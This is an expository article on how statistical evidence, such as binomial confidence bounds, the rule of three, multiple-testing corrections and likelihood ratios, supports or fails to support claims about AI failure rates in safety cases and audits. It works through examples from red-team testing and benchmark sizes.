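# Statistical evidence for bounded failure rates in AI safety cases and audits

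## What a claim about a failure rate says

A bounded failure rate is a claim that a system fails less often than a stated rate, such as giving dangerous instructions in fewer than one in a thousand answers or crashing less than once in a million miles. People who build, examine or regulate AI systems make such claims because nobody can test a system on every input it will meet. They test it on some inputs, count the failures, and infer how often it would fail on the rest. Medicine has used the same kind of inference for longer. Kaur (2026) recalls in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals treated small trials in which no harm was observed as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators began to require trials large enough to support a claim of safety.

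In AI, these claims appear mostly in safety cases and audits. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment", in the words of a British defence standard quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and rail industries adopted them later, after disasters in those industries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, "This model fails on fewer than one request in a thousand" is a claim, a set of test results is evidence, and the statistical reasoning from the results to the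 claim is the argument.

A claim about a failure rate is only part of the argument for safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize the field's approach to them in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the test flights ended without a crash.

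In an audit, someone examines a system by choosing cases, scoring them and reporting a verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word more broadly, for a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Within an audit, they distinguish evaluation, which measures a property of a system, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true. An auditor who tests whether a developer's stated failure rate is accurate does both.

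### What the rate belongs to

A trial is what the tester counts as one test. It may be a prompt, a response, a mile driven, or a whole red-team campaign, meaning an organised attempt to make the system misbehave. The failure rate is the probability that one trial ends in failure, given a system, a source of inputs and a rule for what counts as failure. Kaur warns against calling this "the model's failure rate", because it depends not only on the model but also on how the behaviour is elicited, the scoring rule, the threat being considered and the sampling procedure. A change in any of these four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

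A model's failure rate can vary greatly with how it is deployed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 reports the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without helping. The share was 94.67% through the bare programming interface and 99.53% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions ahead of the user's words. The corresponding failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, which differ by a factor of eleven. Neither figure describes the full product, because Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time monitoring it uses in production.

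A failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. Anthropic graded strictly and counted as failures some answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have reported a lower rate from the same transcripts. The figures also apply to only one version of the model. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Anthropic moved to Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks after the date on the card.

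A failure rate also depends on the unit of counting. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users, not model failures, but a failure rate would shift in the same way between "per user" and "per message". The unit is even easier to get wrong in adaptive testing. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they depend on one another. To run a second trial, the tester has to restart the campaign with a different operator or random seed.

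The failure rate also depends on the number of attempts in each trial. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries at each prompt and the other had one. If a single try succeeds with probability 0.01, at least one of 392 independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The same system can therefore have a 1% failure rate per response and a 98% failure rate per prompt over 392 tries.

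### Kinds of claim

Six kinds of claim are common, and they differ a good deal in how much they promise.

| Claim | Example | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate below a threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests from ordinary users gets a harmful answer | Average |
| No worse than another system | The new version gives harmful answers no more often than the old one | Average, for both systems |
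| No sizeable group of inputs with a high rate | No topic with at least 1% of traffic has a rate above 1 in 100 | Worst group, with an average inside each group |
| No single prompt with a high rate | No prompt gets a harmful answer more than 1 time in 100 | Worst case over prompts |
| Limit on failures over a deployment | The system gives at most ten harmful answers in its first year | Total: the average rate times the volume of use |
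| Absence of a capability | No method of elicitation gets a working weapon design from the model | Worst case over methods |

Let p(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x. For a language model, p(x) is often between 0 and 1 because the model generates its answers partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found many queries for which it was below 0.01 but not zero, meaning that the model almost always refuses but occasionally complies. The average failure rate is the average of p(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

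A system can have a low average failure rate and still fail often on one topic. Suppose a topic makes up 0.5% of traffic, and the system fails on a tenth of those requests and on nothing else. The average rate is 0.0005, below a threshold of 0.001, but people who ask about that topic still get a failure one time in ten. A milder form of this imbalance appears in real tests. Fable 5.1 scored nearly two percentage points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on harmful requests through the bare interface, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to one of sixteen policy areas, illegal substances.

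A claim about every prompt is stricter still. A prompt that always fails but makes up one in ten million uses adds only 0.0000001 to the average, and a random sample of ordinary size is unlikely to contain it. Jones and colleagues therefore define a more modest quantity called the worst-query risk, which is the largest p(x) among the n queries a deployment receives. It tends to rise with n because a larger set of queries is more likely to include unusual prompts. They also define a behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose p(x) exceeds a chosen cut-off. This measures how common the bad prompts are, but not how bad the worst one is.

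Claiming that an AI system is no worse than another seems easier than claiming a bound on its failure rate, but it is a weaker claim. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare an AI system with human or automated predecessors that were never formally certified, so the system and its predecessor could both have high failure rates. The comparison also needs the same inputs, scoring rule and unit for both systems, which the comparison between 392 tries and one did not have.

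Even a small failure rate can produce many failures over a large deployment. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.0001 produces about 1,000 failures a day, and a rate of 0.001 produces about 10,000. A claim that no failure will occur at all concerns what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure in n uses. If every use has the same failure rate p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.0001, it passes 63% after 10,000 uses. To have a 95% chance of no failures in a day of ten million uses, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 195 million. ChatGPT is used at a scale where even a small percentage of users is a large number of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week, as Dataconomy noted in *OpenAI data reveals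 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

A claim that a model lacks a capability differs from a claim about its failure rate because it also covers elicitation methods that nobody has tried yet. One reproduced success is strong evidence against it. A clean result on ordinary prompts is little evidence for it, however many are used, because a model that has the capability but rarely shows it would very probably pass too. Kaur therefore treats this question separately from questions about rates.

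### The binomial model

Suppose an auditor runs 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark of adversarial prompts. The system fails on none of them, a clean result. The developer claims that the failure rate is below a threshold of 0.001. How well do the 520 tests support that claim?

The usual starting point is the binomial model, the same one that describes coin tosses. It has two ingredients besides the number of trials n, which the auditor fixes in advance: every trial fails with the same probability p, and the outcome of one trial has no influence on another. The probability of exactly k failures is then

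P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. For a clean result k is zero and the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n.

With p at exactly 0.001 and n = 520, the expected number of failures is 0.52. The model gives a 59.4% chance of no failures, a 30.9% chance of one, and just under 10% for two or more. So a system exactly at the threshold, which does not satisfy the claim, would produce the auditor's clean result more often than not. The probability of a clean result would be about 0.5% if the true rate were 0.01, and 94.9% if it were 0.0001. The test therefore distinguishes a failure rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand rather well, but has little power to distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

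An auditor can assume a single p, even though p(x) varies widely from prompt to prompt, if they draw each prompt independently and at random from the source of inputs and run it once. Every trial then has the same chance of failure before the draw, namely the average of p(x), and the binomial model holds exactly for that average. The model breaks down when the prompts are variations on a few templates, because they tend to fail together. A hand-picked list raises a further difficulty, since its average need not match the average in real use. OpenAI says that it chose the cases in its own mental-health tests for their difficulty, and that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

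### Frequency and belief

The word "probability" has two meanings in this subject. One is long-run frequency. In this sense, a failure rate of 0.001 means that if someone kept drawing inputs from the same source forever, the share of failures would settle at one in a thousand. The rate is a fixed but unknown fact about the system and its conditions, so it makes no sense to ask for the probability that it is below 0.001. Probability applies instead to how a method behaves. A statistician can compute how often a given test would pass a bad system if people repeated the test many times, and upper confidence bounds are based on that kind of calculation.

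As a degree of belief, probability measures how confident a person is, or ought to be, in a statement, so it makes sense to say "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 0.001." This interpretation requires a starting point. Kaur writes it as prior odds, the probability that the risk is elevated divided by the probability that it is acceptable, before anyone has seen the data. The test results multiply those odds. Two regulators who accept the same 520 results and agree on how strong the evidence is can still end up with different confidence because they began with different odds.

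A developer's board usually wants to know how confident it can be in the particular system being tested. Many standard statistical methods instead give the rate at which the method itself errs, and reports often confuse the two. If a method wrongly passes 5% of bad systems, the chance that a system it passed is bad can be higher or lower than 5%, because that chance also depends on what share of the tested systems are bad.

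### Two ways to err

An auditor who has to give a verdict can make two kinds of error. False certification means passing a system whose true failure rate is at or above the threshold. The opposite error is rejecting a system whose rate is below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the auditor passes a system only if it has no failures in 520 trials. A system with a rate of exactly 0.001 passes 59.4% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.002, double the threshold, still passes about 35% of the time. The auditor also rejects a system with a rate of 0.0005, half the threshold, about 23% of the time.

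Changing the rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the auditor tolerates one failure in the 520 trials, the good system's risk of rejection falls to about 3%, but the system at the threshold now passes 90% of the time. To reduce both errors, the auditor needs more trials, or trials that better distinguish good systems from bad ones.

The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each does. Kaur's rule for someone who thinks in degrees of belief is to deploy when the probability that the system is unsafe, times the harm of deploying an unsafe system, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, times the harm of a needless delay. A regulator who regards an unsafe deployment as a hundred times worse than a needless delay should want odds of at least 100 to 1 in favour of safety before agreeing. A tester who works only with frequencies has no such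 odds and must decide before the test what rate of each error to allow.

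## Bounding a failure rate with a fixed number of tests

The auditor's 520 clean tests cannot support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.001, because a system with exactly that failure rate would pass all of them more often than not. They do support a weaker claim, which the auditor finds by working out how high the failure rate would have to be for a clean result to be surprising.

### From a clean result to an upper bound

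In the binomial model, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. With 520 tests it is 7.4% for a rate of 0.005, and at a slightly higher rate it falls to 5%, the conventional cut-off for a surprising result. Setting

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 520, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.574%, or roughly one failure in 174 trials. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 520 trials without a failure. The bound is almost six times the developer's threshold.

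The rule of three gives nearly the same number. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 520 tests that is 0.58%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, provided the report covers more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives 10%, which is slightly more cautious than the exact formula's 9.5%. For a different confidence level, the tester replaces 0.05 in the exact formula. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for small early trials. At 99% confidence, 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the bound for 520 clean tests rises to 0.88%.

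People sometimes mistake this upper limit for an estimate. Drug regulators expect companies to use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want companies to use it to assign a frequency to some side effects that patients reported only after the drug went on sale. Assigning a frequency this way can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n may be far above the true rate.

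The usual textbook margin of error cannot bound the failure rate when no test has failed. It is 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed share of failures in n tests, so it equals zero whenever q is zero. By this formula, passing a single test would prove that a system never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned clinical researchers that such approximations do not work when no adverse event has occurred.

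The derivation uses no information about how the system works inside. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, point out that a guarantee about an average rate requires only independent draws from the same source. They also prove that a worst-case guarantee requires some known structure that links the model to the tasks. Without it, no feasible number of black-box tests can rule out the possibility that all the model's errors fall on a small set of untested inputs.

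### When some tests fail

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the method to any number of failures. The tester replaces the probability of no failures with the probability of k or fewer, and finds the rate p at which

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = 0.05,

where each term comes from the binomial formula. For k = 0 this is the equation above. For larger k it has no simple solution, but statistical software finds the answer at once. With 520 tests, the results are as follows.

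| Failures in 520 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.91% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 1.21% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 1.48% |
| 5 | 0.96% | 2.01% |

Published intervals often have a lower end as well, in which case the 5% is usually split into 2.5% on each side. This raises the upper end slightly, to 0.71% for 0 failures in 520. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, an observed rate of 3.61% with an exact 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. They found three failures in the 90 cases that came from Claude. The observed rate was about the same, at 3.33%, but the interval was more than twice as wide, from 0.69% to 9.43%.

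*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audits guarantees that a decision rule's violation rate is at most 5%. It counts a guarantee as kept if the whole confidence interval for the rate lies at or below the limit, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. By that standard, the developer's claim of a rate below 0.001 (0.1%) is undetermined after 520 tests without a failure, since the interval runs from 0 to 0.71%. To resolve the undetermined cases, the audit reran each one with 10,000 draws instead of 2,000.

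All these calculations need the number of failures and the number of trials. Developers rarely publish both. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

### How many tests a threshold needs

Before testing, an auditor can use the formula to find how many clean tests would bring the upper bound below a threshold t. This number is the smallest whole number n that is at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − t). A threshold of 1% needs 299 clean tests, 0.1% needs 2,995, and 0.01% needs 29,956. Of the eight widely used test suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts. The largest has 2,100, so none is large enough to establish a failure rate below 0.1% at this standard.

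A plan that allows no failures can often reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the 1% threshold, gets through 299 tests without a failure only 55% of the time. The auditor can allow some failures by running more tests. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The table gives the probability that each plan passes systems with different true failure rates.

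| Plan for a 1% threshold | True rate 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 tests, no failures | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 tests, at most one failure | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 tests, at most two failures | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |

The first column of percentages is the risk of false certification for a system exactly at the threshold, which all three plans hold to 5%. The other columns show each plan's power, the probability that it passes a system with a particular true failure rate below the threshold. Power is used to plan tests. For interpreting their results, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, recommends confidence intervals, because power calculated from the observed data adds nothing to them.

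At the developer's threshold of one in a thousand, a system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 28,400, some 28 times lower than the threshold. An auditor who wants to give the half-rate system an 80% chance of passing needs about 19,440 tests, with up to twelve failures allowed. The auditor could have calculated before testing that no system could pass with 520 tests, because even zero failures would leave the upper bound above the threshold.

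Kaur also calculates the power to detect that one model fails less often than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which give a 22.6% chance of detecting the same drop. Whether AdvBench is underpowered depends on the task, because it is large enough to certify a rate below 1% after a run with no failures.

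### Sampling from a finite set of records

Auditors often examine records of past behaviour, such as one day's conversations or a quarter's code changes. The set is finite, and the auditor does not draw the same record twice. Each clean record then makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to contain the failures, so the binomial formula overstates the chance of missing them. If N records include D failures, the probability that a random sample of n contains none is

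C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

the number of ways to choose n records from the good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n from all of them. Statisticians call this hypergeometric sampling.

Suppose a developer has stored 5,000 answers and claims that fewer than five (0.1%) are harmful. If exactly five were harmful, a random sample of 2,253 would miss all five just under 5% of the time. So 2,253 clean answers are enough to support the claim at 95% confidence, compared with 2,995 for an unlimited source. The saving is small when the sample is a small part of the whole. If the auditor reads only 520 of the 5,000 answers and finds no harmful ones, as many as 27 could still be harmful at the same confidence level. That is 0.54%, only slightly below the earlier 0.57% limit for an unlimited source.

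This smaller number supports a claim about only the 5,000 stored answers. To make a claim about next month's answers, the auditor has to treat the records as draws from an ongoing process and return to the binomial bound. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, between accuracy on one fixed set of questions and accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. An auditor who runs all 520 AdvBench prompts has examined the entire benchmark. The 0.57% bound applies to the larger population and holds only if the 520 prompts resemble a random draw from it.

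In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the same arithmetic to auditing people. They want independent auditors to ask the staff responsible for a piece of work how it functions, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. An audit fails if nobody can explain the work adequately. They calculate how many randomly chosen audits it takes to find at least one failure.

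| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These counts follow from 1 − (1 − p)^n, which assumes independent audits and an unlimited supply of work. If a laboratory completed only 60 pieces of work in a quarter and staff could not explain 15 of them, 14 audits, rather than 17, would give a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 15. Seventeen audits are likely to expose a widespread problem, but finding no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare, because the binomial 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 16%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors look for warning signs when failures are less common, though the random-sampling bound no longer applies to a sample chosen that way.

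### Testing for several dangerous capabilities

The same method applies when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this as a one-sided test. The tester sets a safety threshold, runs n independent trials, counts the k trials in which the model shows the capability, and tests whether the true rate is below the threshold. In the standard exact test, the p-value is the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would show the capability k times or fewer. A p-value of 5% or less supports the claim, which happens exactly when the Clopper-Pearson bound is at or below the threshold. If the model shows the capability in 0 of 520 trials and the threshold is 0.001, the p-value is 0.594, which is too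 high to support the claim.

"Absent" here means only "rarer than the threshold under the elicitation methods used". Even by that modest standard, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support their negative findings. This conclusion depends on the thresholds, which they infer from the accompanying policy claims. But any low threshold requires many trials. Showing at 95% confidence that a capability appears less than 1% of the time takes at least 299. They also derive a sequential version, in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and may stop early. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

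Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which creates more chances for a false pass. Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold on ten capabilities, and the tester tests each one independently, with a 5% risk of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chance is lower if the tests share data and tend to err together, though only a little lower in the calibration checks that *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes.

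The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each test is allowed a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%, so a 1% threshold takes 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299. The correction is valid even if the test results depend on each other. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that it wastes little power if nearly all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent. In a safety audit, however, the null hypothesis for each capability is that the model has it at or above the threshold. Nearly all of these hypotheses are false for a safe model, so a less strict method would gain more power.

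The Simes correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover, is one such method. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the tester can conclude that at least one capability is below the threshold, but not which one. Hochberg's procedure, which builds on Simes, identifies which capabilities pass. If all ten p-values are at most 0.05, all ten capabilities pass, so 299 clean trials for each are enough. If one p-value is above 0.05, the other nine capabilities pass together only if their p-values are at most 0.025, which takes 368 clean trials each.

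*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses Hochberg's procedure to certify which sizes of computation a machine can handle, and notes that the procedure requires independent or positively dependent tests. Without that condition, the Simes guarantee can fail with as few as two negatively correlated tests, according to *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026). Testing each capability on a separate set of random prompts avoids this problem. Sorting one set of answers into mutually exclusive kinds of harm may make the tests negatively correlated, because an answer counted in one category cannot also count in another.

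The need for a correction depends on how the tester reaches a verdict. If the tester clears a model only when it passes all ten tests, the risk of wrongly clearing it is already at most 5%, because any capability above the threshold has at most that chance of passing its own test. But this rule can make it hard for a model below the threshold on every capability to be cleared. A model with a true rate of 0.2% on each capability passes one 299-trial test 55% of the time, but passes all ten only about once in 400 attempts.

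### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that the method gives a correct upper bound at least 95% of the time, whatever the system's true failure rate. Suppose many auditors each run 520 tests on a system whose true failure rate is 0.6%. About 4.4% of them see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.57%, which is too low. The rest see at least one failure and report a bound of 0.91% or more, which is correct. If the true rate were 0.1%, every auditor's bound would be correct, because 0.57% is the smallest bound that 520 tests can produce.

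The 95% is not the probability that this particular system fails less than 0.57% of the time, which the auditor could calculate only with prior odds. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses, the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation holds, which here include independent trials and correct scoring.

Many trained people get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. In one of the studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Researchers have criticized that questionnaire's design, but later surveys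 that used it in Spain and China found similar difficulties.

The misreading can lead a regulator to misjudge how many approved systems are bad. A regulator might test 100 systems, some with a true failure rate of 1% (bad) and the rest with a rate of 0.01% (good), and approve each one that completes 299 tests without a failure. If 20 of the systems are bad, about one of them is approved along with 78 good ones, so roughly 1% of the approved systems are bad. If 80 are bad, about four are approved along with 19 good ones, so about 17% of the approved systems are bad.

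## How much a clean result counts: likelihood ratios and severity

To work out what share of approved systems are bad, a regulator has to know what share were bad before testing, and usually nobody does. Two accounts of evidence, likelihood ratios and severity, don't require that number. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the test results are under two failure rates. Severity is based on how likely the test was to find a failure if the system were bad. On both accounts, the auditor's 520 clean tests are weak evidence for a failure rate below 0.001, but the accounts define evidence differently and lead to different verdicts in some audits.

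### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking stated the law of likelihood in 1965, and the statistician Richard Royall later based a full account of evidence on it. Under the law, data favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they were more probable under A than under B. Royall adds that the likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), an essay by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, quotes Royall's version of the law in full before attacking it.

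A system with a failure rate of 0.001 completes 520 tests without a failure 59.4% of the time, and a system with a rate of 0.0005 does so 77.1% of the time. The clean result therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of 0.771/0.594, or 1.30. Each hypothesis has to be simple, meaning that it names one exact rate, because "below 0.001" on its own gives no single probability for a clean result.

A likelihood is the probability of the data if a hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. A failure rate of exactly zero makes a clean result certain, so its likelihood is 1, but 520 clean tests do not justify concluding that the system never fails. The law of likelihood answers only the question of how to read the data as evidence for one hypothesis against another. Royall separates that question from two others: what to believe after seeing the data, and what to do.

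Mayo's *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) works through one of Royall's medical examples, in which a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. These results favour a success rate of 0.8 over 0.2 by a factor of 4, but favour 0.2 over 0.9 by a factor of 22, so whether they support 0.2 depends on the rate it is compared with. According to a comment under *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, Royall's rule of thumb is to disregard ratios below 8, or below 32 for a more cautious reader. The auditor's ratio of 1.30 is far below both thresholds.

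### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, applies the likelihood ratio to red-team results. Let p_u be an unacceptable failure rate and p_s an acceptable one. The probability of a clean result is (1 − p_u)^n under the first and (1 − p_s)^n under the second, so the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Kaur puts the likelihood under the unacceptable rate in the numerator, so values below 1 point towards safety. For 520 tests and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, Λ₀ is 0.77, which is the reciprocal of the 1.30 above and represents the same evidence. Someone who began with 50% confidence in each rate would end with about 44% confidence in the higher one.

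For a single failure in n tests, the ratio is

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1),

which comes to 1.54 for the same two rates. One failure is therefore somewhat stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean result is for the lower one, though neither amounts to much. On the separate question of whether the model has a capability at all, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure produces a false alarm. Kaur warns against setting that figure beside 0.77, because the two answer different questions.

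The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. Kaur defines one ceiling for evidence of danger and another for evidence of safety. With these rates, a failure on every test would multiply the odds of danger by 2^520. A clean result is the best possible evidence of safety, so 520 tests can multiply the odds of safety by at most 1.30. A stricter scoring rule can raise the ceiling because it changes the rates, but relabelling or aggregating the results afterwards cannot.

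As the rates rise, a clean result becomes more surprising under the higher rate and so more informative. Kaur finds the point at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight in opposite directions, so that Λ₀ × Λ₁ = 1. If the acceptable rate is r times the unacceptable one, this happens when p_u is approximately

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)].

For 520 tests and r = 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.00133. At that rate, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.41, and one failure favours the higher rate by the same factor. Above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure. Kaur reports that when p_u is 0.01, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio).

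That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a single failure also favours the lower rate when the higher rate is above about 0.0027, twice the crossing rate. In 520 tests, a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and a system with half that rate between two and three times. One failure is closer to what the safer system would produce, and it favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8, compared with 13.7 for a clean result.

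### How many clean tests move the odds

Kaur solves the formula for the number of clean tests needed to favour half of a given failure rate over the full rate by a chosen factor.

| Factor in favour of half the rate | Rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

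The number of tests required grows tenfold each time the rate falls tenfold. With a budget of 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot favour the lower rate by even a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises basing the argument on other kinds of evidence rather than building larger benchmarks.

The table assumes that the system passes. A system whose true failure rate is half the unacceptable rate would complete 4,602 tests without a failure only 10% of the time, and the 9,204 tests needed for a factor of 100 only 1% of the time. Plans that allow a few failures have the same advantage here as they do with confidence bounds.

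How large a factor is enough follows from Kaur's deployment rule. If an unsafe release is L times as harmful as a needless delay, and the prior odds that the system is unsafe are O, the rule permits deployment when

Λ₀ ≤ 1/(L × O).

A likelihood ratio doesn't require a prior, but a decision based on it does. With L at 100 and even prior odds, a regulator needs Λ₀ to be 0.01 or less, which takes 9,204 clean tests when comparing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate. A regulator who starts from odds of ten to one in favour of safety needs 4,602 clean tests, and one who starts from ten to one against needs 13,806.

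### Choosing the two rates

All of these figures depend on which two rates the tester compares. Kaur mostly compares a rate with half that rate because, according to Kaur, safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Other pairs of rates give very different figures from the same 520 tests.

| Rates compared | A clean result favours | One failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.0009 | the lower, by 1.05 | the higher, by 1.05 |
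| 0.001 and 0.0005 | the lower, by 1.30 | the higher, by 1.54 |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | the lower, by 1.60 | the higher, by 6.3 |
| 0.002 and 0.0005 | the lower, by 2.2 | the higher, by 1.8 |
| 0.01 and 0.0005 | the lower, by 143 | the lower, by 7.1 |

A developer could truthfully report that the clean result favours a rate of 0.0005 by 143 to 1. This is only strong evidence against a rate of 0.01, but a reader might take it as strong support for a rate below 0.001.

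Kaur's pessimism about the one-in-a-thousand threshold is still justified with the new pair of rates. A clean result is certain if the failure rate is zero, and no other rate can make it more likely. So 520 clean tests can favour a lower rate over 0.001 by a factor of at most 1/0.594, or 1.68. The limit on what 100,000 tests can achieve is almost as stable. It moves only from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 144,000 when we compare the unacceptable rate with zero instead of with half of itself.

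The crossing rate, the unacceptable rate at which a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence, is more sensitive to the choice of acceptable rate. For 520 tests, it rises from 0.00133 to 0.00246 if the acceptable rate is a tenth of the unacceptable one instead of half. At an unacceptable rate of 0.002, a clean result is therefore weaker evidence than a single failure if the acceptable rate is a tenth of that, but stronger if it is half. The choice also changes how many clean tests are needed to favour the lower rate over 0.001 by a factor of ten. It takes 4,602 if the lower rate is 0.0005, 2,558 if it is 0.0001, and about 23,000 if it is 0.0009. A published likelihood ratio is incomplete without an explanation of why the tester chose both rates.

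### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Running more tests strengthens the evidence, and so does using a more discriminating test. Kaur extends the formula to red-team campaigns by replacing the two failure rates with two elicitation rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign elicits the harmful behaviour from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail to elicit it, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

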